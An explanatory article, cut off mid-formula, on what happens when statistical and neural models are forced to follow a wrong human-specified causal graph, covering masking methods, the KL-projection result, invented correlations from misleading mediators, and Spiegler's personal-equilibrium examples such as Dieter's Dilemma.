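# What happens when a model is forced to obey a wrong human-specified causal structure

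## What does it mean to build a causal assumption into a model?

A causal constraint makes a statistical model or a neural network conform to people's beliefs about what causes what. The model's builders decide which variables may influence which, which features must play no part, or which intermediate concepts a decision has to pass through, and the model learns the rest from data. These beliefs are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. When they are, the model learns something different from what it would have learned from the data alone.

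Many clinical risk calculators use the patient's race as an input, and the medical profession is divided over whether to remove it, because some of these adjustments rest on dubious data or grew out of biased beliefs about race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested the effect of removing race from a model of colorectal cancer risk. Using data on 77,836 adults from a cohort study in the southeastern United States, they fitted two models of ten-year risk, one blind to race and one that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.80 times the odds of getting it. For Black participants the figure was 1.02, so family history carried almost no information, probably because it was less reliably recorded (Black participants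 more often did not know their relatives' history). The race-blind model used a single figure for everyone, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also underpredicted risk for Black participants overall. They made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the top half of risk, against 74.4% with race included. Removing race barely changed how Black participants ranked by risk relative to one another, so the harm was mostly in the level of risk that the model assigned to them.

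Leaving race out of the model was enough to produce this result, even if nobody believed that race was irrelevant, because the fitted model then had no way to represent the link.

### The vocabulary, on four variables

The Asia network is a standard teaching example from 1988. In the story that goes with it, as *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives it, a patient complains of breathlessness, and the doctor knows that lung cancer and bronchitis are possible causes and that smoking makes both more likely. Four of its variables are enough here:

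smoking → lung cancer → breathlessness
smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness

*Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester, 2022) gives the full probability tables. In them, half the people smoke. Lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, and bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The full network also includes tuberculosis. For patients without it, the chance of breathlessness is 90% with both lung cancer and bronchitis, 80% with bronchitis alone, 70% with lung cancer alone and 10% with neither. The percentages below follow from these figures.

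The diagram is a causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it, so the two diseases are the parents of breathlessness. Whether a cause counts as a parent depends on which other variables are in the graph. Smoking causes cancer, for example, but it is no longer a parent of cancer once the graph includes the biological steps between them.

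Lung cancer and bronchitis are mediators, variables through which a cause (smoking) acts on its effect (breathlessness). Once a doctor knows about both diseases, the patient's smoking adds nothing to the prediction of breathlessness. That is a conditional independence, and the graph amounts to a list of them. It lets the joint probability of all four variables break up into small pieces, each variable given its parents:

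P(smoking) × P(lung cancer | smoking) × P(bronchitis | smoking) × P(breathlessness | lung cancer, bronchitis)

Smoking is also a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. In this example, neither lung cancer nor bronchitis causes the other, but 57% of people with lung cancer have bronchitis, compared with 44% of people without lung cancer.

Breathlessness is a collider, meaning a common effect of the two diseases. Colliders behave the opposite way, because holding one fixed creates a correlation between its causes. Among smokers, the two diseases are independent, so 10% have lung cancer whether or not they have bronchitis. Among breathless smokers, 11% of those with bronchitis have lung cancer, compared with 44% of those without, because bronchitis can't explain the second group's breathlessness.

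An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows into it. Finding bronchitis in a patient raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 7%, because bronchitis is evidence of smoking, but giving a patient bronchitis leaves the probability at 5.5%.

Lastly, some graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the standard test. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring arrow direction, and have the same colliders, counting only those whose parents are not directly connected. Both conditions still hold if the arrow from smoking to lung cancer is reversed, so that cancer makes people smoke. But only the original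 graph implies that banning cigarettes would prevent cancer.

### What an arrow claims, and how a graph goes wrong

People tend to look at the arrows in a graph and ask whether each is justified. The stronger claims are in the gaps. Epidemiologists draw an arrow from P to Q if they suspect a direct effect in at least one person, or if they are merely unwilling to rule one out. To leave the arrow out is to claim that P has no direct effect on Q in anybody, as Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto point out in *Causal Diagrams* (2020). A model with the arrow can still learn that the effect is zero, whereas a model without it cannot learn anything else. Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024), in *CaTs and DAGs*, accordingly advise people in doubt to include more arrows rather than fewer. (A drawn arrow is not entirely free, though. It commits its author to a direction, since a graph without loops cannot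 also have the arrow going back.)

A misspecified graph is one that differs from the true causal structure, and it can do so in several ways:

- A missing arrow. Without smoking → bronchitis, a single figure of 45% has to serve for smokers (truly 60%) and non-smokers (truly 30%), and more data does not help.
- An extra arrow. Adding smoking → breathlessness doubles the table for breathlessness from four entries to eight. With enough data the paired entries come out equal, so the model pays in data and ends up in the right place.
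- A reversed arrow. Some reversals, like the one that has cancer causing smoking, leave predictions intact and ruin any advice about what to change. Others show up in the data. If breathlessness caused bronchitis, smoking and breathlessness would be independent among people with the same cancer status, and they are not.
- A missing variable. Take smoking out, and the two diseases still correlate, with nothing left in the graph to account for it except a false arrow between them.
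- A badly defined variable. "Not smoking" may mean never having started or having quit last year, and the two need not have the same effect. Suzuki and colleagues also urge care with variables such as race and sex, where it is unclear what setting them from outside would mean. In the colorectal study the trouble was with "family history", which in fact meant *reported* family history; the main analysis put "don't know" together with "no".

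### Where the constraint enters

A hard constraint rules out any model that violates it, while a soft constraint only penalizes violations, either in the training loss or in the score used to choose between models.

The most literal way to impose a graph is to cut connections inside the network. The causal transformer, or CaT, of Vowels and colleagues does this to attention, the operation by which each element of a transformer's input gathers information from the others. Normally an element gets a score for every other element, a step called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the element takes the weighted average. In CaT the elements are variables, and a grid of ones and zeros copied from the graph decides which scores count. To predict breathlessness, the network may draw on lung cancer and bronchitis; the entries for smoking, and for breathlessness itself, are zero.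 (The printed formula multiplies the forbidden scores by zero *before* the softmax, which taken literally would still leave them some weight. A complete block needs a score of minus infinity, or a mask after the softmax.)

This is harder in a network with several layers. In a stack of masked layers, information about smoking can move to the lung-cancer position in the first layer and from there to breathlessness in the second, even though each step respects the graph. *Transforming Causality* (2025), which uses masks to find causes in time series, handles this by keeping source and target variables separate. CaT starts each variable's prediction from a learned vector that contains no information about the patient, and every layer reads the original inputs rather than the partial predictions for other variables. To estimate the effect of an intervention, the user sets one variable and the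 network recomputes its descendants in causal order, feeding each prediction into the next, so errors can build up along a long chain.

Researchers can also test the finished network by changing its inputs. *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026) masks attention in its control model according to the known connections between signals. It then alters the history of signals that should not affect the predictions and checks that the predictions stay the same.

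Masks can also impose hard constraints elsewhere in a model. Vowels and colleagues mask the weights of a plain fully connected network, and Pros and Vitrià (2024), in *Neural Networks with Causal Graph Constraints*, split the inputs into groups that may interact. One group holds all the parents of the outcome, and each parent also shares a group with its own ancestors (the network handles the treatment separately). In the breathlessness example, this lets any two of smoking and the two diseases interact before the network combines the groups, but not all three at once.

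A causal assumption can also adjust attention without blocking it. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) does this in causal foundation models, which are transformers that train on many simulated datasets and then estimate the effects of interventions in a new one. According to *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the first generation of these models accepted only raw data, so users could not enter what they already knew about which variables caused which. Reuter and colleagues let the user mark each ordered pair of variables as "is a cause, direct or indirect", "is not a cause" or "unknown". The network adds a learned bonus to the attention scores for causes, subtracts a learned penalty for non-causes and leaves the scores for unknown pairs unchanged. On simulated linear data, this did better than a hard mask on the known non-causes, though all the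 gains were small in absolute terms. *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a different method from CaT, does something similar for language models by turning human priors into signals about individual words that guide attention during training.

A penalty in the loss imposes a causal assumption as a soft constraint, without changing the architecture. The model is trained to minimize its prediction error plus λ times a measure of how much it violates the assumption. A larger λ enforces the assumption more strictly, and setting λ to zero removes the constraint. Rabaey and colleagues penalize a network when its prediction changes with a variable that should be irrelevant. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) penalizes reliance on features outside an estimated causal set. Interchange intervention training, another soft method, trains a network's internal parts to respond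 to swapped values as the nodes of a chosen graph would.

Choosing the input features is the oldest and crudest method, and it imposes a hard constraint. The race-blind model, for example, could not use race at all, but it could still use anything correlated with race. Concept bottleneck models impose a hard constraint through their architecture, which makes them first predict concepts that people have named and then compute the answer from those concepts alone.

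The causal graph can even be used after training. Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, trained 100 identical networks on simulated data to predict breast density from estrogen levels and genetic instability. For each network, they replaced the true densities with its predictions, measured how poorly the altered dataset fitted the graph, and added a weighted version of that measure to the prediction error. They then selected the network with the lowest total. On nine test sets with shifted distributions, ordinary validation error barely tracked performance, while the combined score tracked it noticeably better. This is a soft constraint, and it can only affect the choice among networks that are already trained.

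### Why impose structure at all?

One reason to build in a causal assumption is that data are scarce. The seven binary variables of the Asia network have 128 possible combinations, so an unrestricted model has to estimate 127 probabilities, while a model that uses the graph needs only 20. This count does not apply to neural networks, but they have a related problem. Pros and Vitrià argue that when data are limited, a network learns interactions between variables that belong to no real mechanism and uses them as shortcuts.

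Another reason to build in a causal assumption is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier trained on images of camels on sand and cows on grass may label a camel in a meadow as a cow. Bhasker and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system widely used in American emergency departments, which missed 67% of sepsis cases in one external evaluation. They attribute this to superficial correlations and quirks of particular sites. Modelers who add a causal constraint hope that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same from one hospital to the next, even when everything else about the patients changes.

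Imposing the correct graph can worsen prediction on familiar data, as a simulation by Vowels and colleagues shows. They gave CaT either the true graph or one of two false ones, then had it predict an outcome and estimate a treatment's effect on that outcome. The mean squared prediction error was 1.004 with the true graph and about 0.556 with either false one. The error in the estimated effect was 0.058 with the true graph and 2.314 and 1.382 with the false ones. (The paper states in one sentence that the correct graph also predicted better, but its results table shows the opposite.) The correct graph keeps the model from using some correlations that improve prediction but may not hold in a new setting. So a low prediction error on familiar data is poor evidence that a graph is right. Vowels and colleagues expect the gain in robustness to depend on how well the assumed graph matches the true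 process.

Readability matters as well, especially in medicine. A doctor can object to a particular arrow in a causal graph, which is not possible with a matrix of weights. Rabaey and colleagues count this readability among the main attractions of Bayesian networks (causal graphs with probability tables attached), but such networks cannot take in images or free text directly. Neural networks can, which is why researchers want to put the graph inside one.

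The last motive is to control what counts as a reason for a decision. It differs in kind from the others because it can rest on a value judgment, which no dataset can refute. A designer who bars race from a risk calculator may have no opinion on whether race predicts cancer, but may hold that a patient's access to screening should not depend on it. The fitted model is the same whether the designer means that race should not matter or that it does not. In the cohort that Zink and colleagues studied, barring race led the model to flag fewer Black patients as high-risk, although their cancer rates were higher.

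## What does a model learn when it is fitted through the wrong graph?

A model that can't use a variable predicts by averaging over it. The race-blind cancer model did this when it learned a single family-history figure for everyone. A full causal graph can force this kind of averaging on many variables at once. The model then multiplies the results, and the product can contain relationships that nobody put in and that the data don't show.

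Call the true distribution p and the imposed graph G. Fitting p through G gives

p_G(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | assumed parents of xᵢ)

Every factor in this product is a correct conditional probability that anyone with enough data can measure. Any error comes from multiplying the factors, which is valid only if each variable is independent of the other variables before it, given its assumed parents. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, used the formula to describe people who interpret facts through a mistaken causal story, and economists have since worked out much of the theory of what such people come to believe.

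### Why training ends up at p_G

Take a model that assigns a probability q(x) to each case x. Maximum-likelihood training picks the q that gives the observed data the highest average log-probability. With enough data, that average settles at

E_p[log q(x)] = E_p[log p(x)] − KL(p ‖ q)

where E_p means the average over cases drawn from p, and

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the log-probability per case that one loses by using q when the truth is p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The term E_p[log p(x)] is the same for every model, so maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the divergence.

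The graph requires q to be a product with one factor per variable, each conditioned only on that variable's assumed parents. The log of a product is a sum, so training can fit each factor separately. The best factor for xᵢ is the true p(xᵢ | assumed parents), because any other choice has a positive divergence from it. The product of these factors, p_G, is therefore the closest distribution to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all those that obey the graph.

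A masked neural network also learns p_G if it is trained to maximize log-probability, is flexible enough to represent each factor, and the optimizer finds the optimum. With squared error, it learns only the conditional averages. Under a soft constraint, a small λ leaves the network near p, and raising λ moves it toward p_G.

How far is p_G from p? Put the variables in an order in which assumed causes come before their effects. The chain rule of probability writes p exactly, as a product in which each variable depends on *all* of its predecessors. Comparing that product with p_G, factor by factor, gives

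KL(p ‖ p_G) = Σᵢ I(xᵢ ; excluded predecessors of xᵢ | assumed parents of xᵢ)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the average log-probability that the excluded predecessors would add to a prediction of xᵢ that already uses the parents. A term is zero only if the excluded predecessors are irrelevant to xᵢ given the parents. The formula does not depend on the sample size or the size of the network, so more data brings the fitted model closer to p_G but does not change the distance from p_G to p.

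### A false link from sixteen rows

Ambuehl and colleagues give a dataset small enough to check by hand. It has sixteen rows and three binary variables, and its true graph is X → Y ← Z. Each combination of X and Z occurs in four rows, so the two are independent. Y equals 1 in one of the four rows where X and Z are both 0, and in three of the four rows for every other combination, so Y is roughly the logical OR of X and Z.

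Now impose the chain X → Y → Z. The factors come straight from counting rows:

- X equals 1 in half of the sixteen rows.
- Y equals 1 in six of the eight rows with X=1 (0.75) and in four of the eight with X=0 (0.50).
- Z equals 1 in six of the ten rows with Y=1 (0.60) and in two of the six with Y=0 (0.33).

To predict Z from X, the fitted chain goes through Y:

P_G(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.533
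P_G(Z=1 | X=0) = 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.467

In the data, both probabilities are exactly 0.5. The chain has invented a link between X and Z out of correct ingredients.

The chain goes wrong because it uses the same P(Z | Y) for both values of X. When X is 0, Y is informative about Z, which equals 1 in 75% of the rows with Y=1 and 25% of the rows with Y=0. When X is 1, the share is 50% whatever the value of Y, because X alone is enough to make Y likely. The chain pools the rows for both values of X, which gives 60% for Y=1 and 33% for Y=0. It then applies these pooled figures to rows with X=1, where Y is usually 1, and predicts that Z is probably 1 as well.

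A chain could avoid the false link by ignoring Y when it predicts Z. Then P(Z=1) would be 0.5 for both values of X, as it should be. But Y and Z are associated, and dropping that association would raise the divergence from 0.046 to 0.094 bits per row. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the chain with the false link, because it minimizes divergence over the whole distribution, even when that makes a particular prediction less accurate.

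The chain also distorts what the model learns from the data about Y. Its only independence assumption is that X and Z are unrelated once Y is known, so the model must treat X and Z as contributing separately to the odds of Y.

| X | Z | P(Y=1), data | P(Y=1), fitted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

In the fitted model, X and Z each triple the odds of Y whether or not the other is present, but in the data the second cause adds nothing. No amount of data would correct this, because a chain cannot represent a cause whose effect depends on whether another cause is present.

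The divergence of 0.046 bits is easy to miss in a small sample. These sixteen rows are only 1.7 times as probable under the true model as under the fitted chain. With 160 rows in the same proportions, the factor would be more than 150.

### Which predictions survive

If the imposed graph is Markov equivalent to the true one, using it doesn't change any prediction from observed values, though it may change predictions about interventions. The two graphs factor the joint distribution differently, but the product is the same, just as p(x)p(y | x) equals p(y)p(x | y). The reversed chain Z → Y → X and the fork X ← Y → Z would also have given 0.533 from the sixteen rows.

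A graph that isn't equivalent to the true one can still give the right joint distribution for some groups of variables. Spiegler (2017), in *Data Monkeys*, showed that a group's joint distribution is right for every possible p if and only if the group is an ancestral clique in the imposed graph or in a graph Markov equivalent to it. A clique is a group in which every two variables have an arrow between them, and it is ancestral if it contains all the parents of its members. The distribution of such a group is right because its factors form a complete chain rule with no independence assumed inside the group, while the factors for all the other variables sum to one and drop out.

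In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Y form an ancestral clique. Y and Z do not, because the pair leaves out Y's parent, X, but they do in the equivalent reversed chain, Z → Y → X. X and Z do not form one in any equivalent graph, because none has an arrow between them. In the sixteen rows, the fitted chain reproduces the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z) exactly but gets (X, Z) wrong.

The weakest requirement is that the model get each variable right on its own, and the fitted chain meets it. Its probabilities of Z=1, 0.533 and 0.467, average to 0.5, the true share of rows with Z=1. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* explains that this holds for any graph without an unlinked collider, which is a variable with two parents that have no arrow between them. Such a model can be wrong about particular cases, but when it predicts one variable from another, its errors cancel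 out on average. If the graph contains an unlinked collider, there is always some distribution p for which the average prediction of some variable is wrong.

In Spiegler's example, a consumer reads product reviews. Half the products are good. A good product earns a score of 1 and a bad one a score of 0, and a sponsored review adds a point. The consumer knows how often firms sponsor reviews but assumes that sponsorship is unrelated to quality, so the imposed graph is quality → score ← sponsorship. If sponsoring costs next to nothing, the firm's best plan is to sponsor half the reviews of bad products and none of the reviews of good ones. Two thirds of the products with a score of 1 are then good. The consumer, who thinks that every product has the same one-in-four chance of a sponsored review, estimates three quarters. Across all products, the consumer's estimated probability that a product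 is good averages 56%, although only half are good, and the fitting procedure never corrects this error.

(Unlinked colliders are also what makes the direction of an arrow testable. In a graph without them, any single arrow could belong to an equivalent graph in which it points the other way. So the graphs that risk a wrong average are exactly those whose arrows have directions that observational data could contradict.)

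Spiegler proves that when the data are Gaussian, meaning that the variables jointly follow a bell curve, the average predictions are right for any graph, even one with an unlinked collider. The variance can still be wrong, so Ambuehl and colleagues overstate the result when they say that each variable's whole distribution is right. Suppose an outcome is half of one cause plus half of another plus noise, all three variables have variance 1, and the causes correlate at 0.5. A graph that leaves the causes unlinked predicts a variance of 0.75 for the outcome, because it omits the part that comes from the causes moving together. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, prove that an unlinked collider distorts some variance for almost all Gaussian data.

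Adding an arrow can make a prediction worse, which qualifies the advice of Vowels and colleagues to include arrows when in doubt. An extra arrow that keeps the order of the variables never increases the total divergence, and in an otherwise correct graph it does no lasting harm. In a graph that is already wrong, it can spread an existing error to another prediction. Spiegler shows this with four binary variables, A, B, C and D, that are all copies of one coin flip. C is 1 if A or B is 1, and D is 1 if B and C are both 1. The imposed graph has the arrows A → C ← B and C → D. It wrongly makes A and B independent, but it predicts D from C perfectly. Adding the arrow B → D, which belongs to the real mechanism, makes that prediction worse. When C is 1, the model assigns equal probability to three combinations of A and B. B is 1 in only two of them, so the model gives D = 1 a probability of 2/3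 instead of 1. Its average prediction for D falls from 1/2, which is correct, to 1/3. The total divergence is one bit with or without the extra arrow.

Errors are guaranteed to average out when the model predicts from a single observed variable. When it predicts from several at once, the guarantee holds only if every pair of those variables is joined by an arrow, or if the variables fall into groups of that kind with no path from one group to another. Predicting Y from both X and Z in the fitted chain meets neither condition, though the average prediction there, 0.626, is still very close to the true share of 0.625.

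### How large can an invented correlation get?

Suppose a drug company wants to show that its new drug prolongs life, but ten-year survival data won't be available for another decade. So the company measures how the dose (x₁) correlates with some biomarker (x₂), looks up how that biomarker correlated with ten-year survival (x₃) in earlier patients, and assumes that the drug affects survival only through the biomarker. In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020) use this case to ask how strong a correlation between dose and survival the model x₁ → x₂ → x₃ can produce when the two are in fact uncorrelated.

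Scale every variable to mean 0 and variance 1, and write ρ₁₂ and ρ₂₃ for the two measured correlations. Fitting the chain then means running two regressions:

x₂ = ρ₁₂ x₁ + ε₂
x₃ = ρ₂₃ x₂ + ε₃

Substituting x₂ = ρ₁₂x₁ + ε₂ into x₃ = ρ₂₃x₂ + ε₃ gives x₃ = ρ₁₂ρ₂₃x₁ + ρ₂₃ε₂ + ε₃. The chain model falsely assumes that the error ε₃ is unrelated to x₁, so the fitted correlation between x₁ and x₃ is the product ρ₁₂ρ₂₃.

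The two measured correlations can't both be close to 1, because a biomarker that nearly duplicates the dose can't also nearly duplicate something unrelated to the dose. The three true correlations have to form a valid correlation matrix, whose determinant can't be negative. When the true correlation between x₁ and x₃ is zero, this requires ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃² ≤ 1. The product ρ₁₂ρ₂₃ is then at most 1/2, which it reaches when both correlations equal 1/√2, or about 0.71.

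That happens when x₂ = (x₁ + x₃)/√2. The intermediate variable is therefore most misleading when it is a sum of two unrelated variables and the graph places it between them. The sixteen rows contain a milder form of this mistake. X and Y correlate at 0.26, as do Y and Z, and the fitted chain gives X and Z a correlation of 0.07.

Longer chains allow larger errors, and geometry explains why. One can picture each variable as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Uncorrelated variables are at 90°. One intermediate, placed halfway, splits this into two steps of 45°, and cos 45° × cos 45° = 0.5. Two intermediates give three steps of 30°, and the product rises to 0.65. For a true correlation r and a chain of n variables, the largest possible fitted correlation is

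( cos( arccos(r) / (n − 1) ) )ⁿ⁻¹

| Intermediate variables | Largest fitted correlation, true r = 0 | Largest fitted correlation, true r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A long enough chain can bring the figure as close to 1 as you like, even if the true correlation is negative. The cosine of a small angle falls short of 1 by about half the square of the angle. Doubling the number of steps halves each angle and cuts the shortfall per step to a quarter, so the total shortfall halves.

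A more elaborate graph can't beat the chain, provided the fitted model must get each variable's individual distribution right. Eliaz and colleagues impose this condition because even a lay audience might notice an error such as a prediction of wild inflation in a country with stable prices. The condition rules out unlinked colliders for almost all Gaussian data. In the remaining graphs, clusters of linked variables can be combined into single variables, which leaves a chain no longer than the original graph.

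The 2019 version of the paper shows that, without the condition, a model with a single regression equation and one badly chosen control variable can produce a correlation of almost 0.71 between uncorrelated variables. But the error can be detected from the variance the model predicts. If the control has a correlation of −0.9 with x₁, the fitted correlation is 0.67, and the model predicts a variance of 9.5 for an outcome whose true variance is 1.

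All these figures are maximums, and reaching them requires a suitable intermediate variable. Eliaz and colleagues tested how easy it is to find one in a World Health Organization database with hundreds of health and economic variables by country. They took pairs of variables with a true correlation near zero and looked for the intermediate that produced the largest fitted correlation. The result was modest with ten candidates but came close to 0.5 with hundreds. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who looks for the most convincing mediator in a large dataset is running the same search.

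Letting an algorithm choose the graph doesn't help if somebody has already picked the variables this way. The Chow-Liu algorithm, a standard method for finding the best-fitting graph in which each variable has at most one parent, would also select the misleading chain.

In one of the pairs, the share of people living in cities and deaths from liver cancer, the true correlation was 0.05. With coal consumption as the intermediate variable, the model's correlation was 0.43, against a maximum of 0.525. This result can seem plausible, since one could suppose that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. No arrow points into urbanization, the first variable in the chain, so under this graph the correlation can only mean that urbanization causes liver cancer.

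## What goes wrong when a model acts on the wrong graph?

Suppose that 20% of children like chess, that these are exactly the children who are good at maths, and that children play chess if and only if they like it. Then every chess player in the data is good at maths and nobody else is. Two graphs fit these data perfectly, maths ability → chess and chess → maths ability. They are Markov equivalent, so nothing in the data favors either one. But if every child had to play chess, 20% would still be good at maths under the first graph, while all of them would be under the second.

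In the first graph, making every child play chess removes the arrow into chess, which is the only link between chess and maths. The second graph has no arrow into chess, so the intervention leaves it unchanged, and the model treats the observed correlation as the effect of chess on maths. A model fitted through the second graph therefore predicts familiar data without error but is wrong by 80 percentage points about the intervention.

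In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2025) uses the chess example to study parents who act on such a belief. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that a graph must be identical to the true one to correctly predict the effects of *every* intervention. But an agent usually controls one variable and cares about only a few others, so a graph with some errors may be enough.

Spiegler showed in 2016 that an agent with a wrong graph sees the effect of its own action correctly, whatever the data, if and only if two conditions hold. First, the action and all the outcomes the agent cares about must form an ancestral clique in its graph or in a Markov equivalent one, which makes the fitted joint distribution of action and outcomes correct. Second, the agent must observe nothing before it acts. Otherwise it can match its action to the circumstances, and the action then correlates with outcomes it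 doesn't cause. The chess-playing parents meet only the first condition, since they know whether their child likes chess.

### Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler's best-known example fails the first condition. A disease produces a harmless symptom. A dietary supplement hides the symptom but doesn't affect the disease, so the true graph is supplement → symptom ← disease. The dieter mistakes the symptom for the cause of the disease and believes the graph is supplement → symptom → disease. In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler 2017), half of all people have the disease, and the symptom appears only in those who have it and don't take the supplement. Being healthy is worth 1 to the dieter, and taking the supplement costs k.

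Let q be the share of occasions on which the dieter takes the supplement. Fitting the data through the dieter's graph takes two steps:

- Without the supplement, the symptom is absent half the time. With it, the symptom is always absent.
- Everyone with the symptom is ill. The people without it are all of the healthy (half the total) plus the ill who took the supplement (q/2 of the total), so the share of them who are healthy is 1/(1+q).

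The model multiplies these figures. It predicts health with probability 1/(1+q) for someone who takes the supplement, and half of that for someone who doesn't. The perceived benefit is the difference:

1/(1+q) − 1/(2(1+q)) = 1/(2(1+q))

The true benefit is zero.

| Share taking the supplement (q) | Predicted health, taking | Predicted health, not taking | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
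| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truth, at any q | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The perceived benefit depends on how often the dieter takes the supplement. Suppose it costs 0.4. If the dieter hardly ever takes it, it seems to be worth 0.5, so the dieter takes it more. If the dieter nearly always takes it, many ill people have no symptom, so the symptom's absence is weaker evidence of health. The supplement then seems to be worth only 0.25, and the dieter takes it less. If q is the probability that the dieter takes it, the perceived benefit is 1/(2(1+q)), which equals the cost when q = 0.25.

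When the supplement costs 0.4, the dieter wastes that amount a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.1. A cheaper supplement can cause a larger average loss. At a cost of 0.25, the dieter takes it every time and loses 0.25 each time. Above 0.5, the dieter never buys it.

The dieter could learn that the supplement has no benefit by comparing the health of people who take it with the health of people who don't, since half of each group is healthy. Spiegler suggests that people may not make this comparison because the data are hard to get, or because the causal story directs their attention to other correlations. A machine under a hard constraint can't represent the comparison, because its graph has no arrow from supplement to disease. Adding that arrow would correct the perceived benefit even if symptom → disease stayed backwards, because all three variables would then form a clique.

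### Personal equilibrium

The balance at q = 0.25 is what Spiegler calls a personal equilibrium. The agent's behavior generates data, the agent fits its graph to those data, and every action it takes with positive probability is optimal according to the fitted model. The definition also assumes that the agent occasionally takes every action by mistake. Otherwise, a dieter who always took the supplement would have no data on what happens without it.

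Spiegler proves that a personal equilibrium always exists, though sometimes only one in which the agent mixes its actions, as the dieter does when the cost is 0.4. A learning system may not reach that equilibrium. In this example, a system that retrains on all its past data would drift toward q = 0.25. One that retrains only on its latest large batch would swing between taking the supplement almost always and almost never, because each extreme makes the other look better.

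Personal equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent starts with a set of models of the world, all of which may be wrong. It ends up believing the ones closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured on the data its own actions produce, and acts optimally given that belief. If the set consists of all distributions that obey a particular graph, the agent is fitting the data through that graph, and the result is a personal equilibrium. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers errors that no graph can express, such as a wrong assumption about the size of an effect.

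Not every wrong graph creates this feedback. For an agent that observes nothing before acting and treats its action as having no causes, there is a simple test. Take each variable that the agent's graph does *not* show as a direct effect of its action. If that variable is in fact independent of the action, given its assumed parents, then changing how often the agent acts leaves its beliefs about the consequences unchanged. The dieter's graph fails the test. Among people without the symptom, all of those who skipped the supplement are healthy, compared with half of those who took it. (Passing the test doesn't make the beliefs correct. An agent that learns how its action affects two outcomes separately, but wrongly treats the outcomes as independent of each other, makes the same mistake however often it acts.)

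When a graph fails the test, feedback normally occurs. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Carbajal and Nachbar proved in *Robust personal equilibrium effects in misspecified causal models* (2025) that it arises for all distributions consistent with the true graph except a set of measure zero, so avoiding it would require choosing the probabilities exactly. The feedback could still be tiny in any given case.

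### When feedback limits the damage

Feedback can also reduce the agent's loss. In the chess example, suppose that making a child play against their taste lowers the payoff by 0.5, while being good at maths raises it by 1. Parents who study data from a time when children played only if they liked it will see a perfect correlation between chess and maths ability, and will make every child play. This loses 0.5 for each of the 80% of children who dislike chess, an average loss of 0.4. But some of the new players are bad at maths, so later parents see a weaker correlation. In equilibrium, parents make a quarter of the children who dislike chess play it, half of all players are good at maths, and the apparent benefit of chess equals the 0.5 lost by making a child play. The average loss falls to 0.1.

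Spiegler shows that when people control for different variables, the extent of this protection depends on whether their sets of control variables are nested. Some parents might compare only children whose parents have a similar scientific background, for instance. The sets are nested if, for any two groups of parents, one controls for everything the other does and perhaps more. With 20% of children liking chess, and taste still the only true cause of maths performance, the average loss can't exceed 0.16 if the sets are nested but can reach 0.8 if they aren't.

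The 2023 version of *Behavioral Causal Inference* shows the reason most clearly, in a case where everybody has the same tastes. Suppose a variable x affects the outcome, and the action doesn't. For x to confound the data, somebody's action has to vary with x. But in Spiegler's model, anyone who can see x controls for it, finds that the action has no effect, and stops varying the action with x. The confounding then disappears, even for people who don't know about x. This argument fails if one group sees only x₁ and another sees only x₂, because each group's behavior can then confound the other group's data.

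The same could happen to a set of AI models that learn from one shared log of their actions, if the designers bar a different feature from each model. Barring features in a nested order would be safer in Spiegler's setting, but his bounds describe a steady state, and he leaves open whether learning reaches one in general. The bounds also don't cover losses along the way, and in the chess example it takes many unwilling players to weaken the correlation.

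Sometimes an agent's own action can cancel an error completely. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, gives the example of businesses that forecast inflation from money growth, θ. In the example, inflation equals money growth plus a random shock, and employment then responds to inflation. The forecasters have this backwards and treat employment as an independent cause of inflation. The correct forecast is θ, but theirs is

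θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ))

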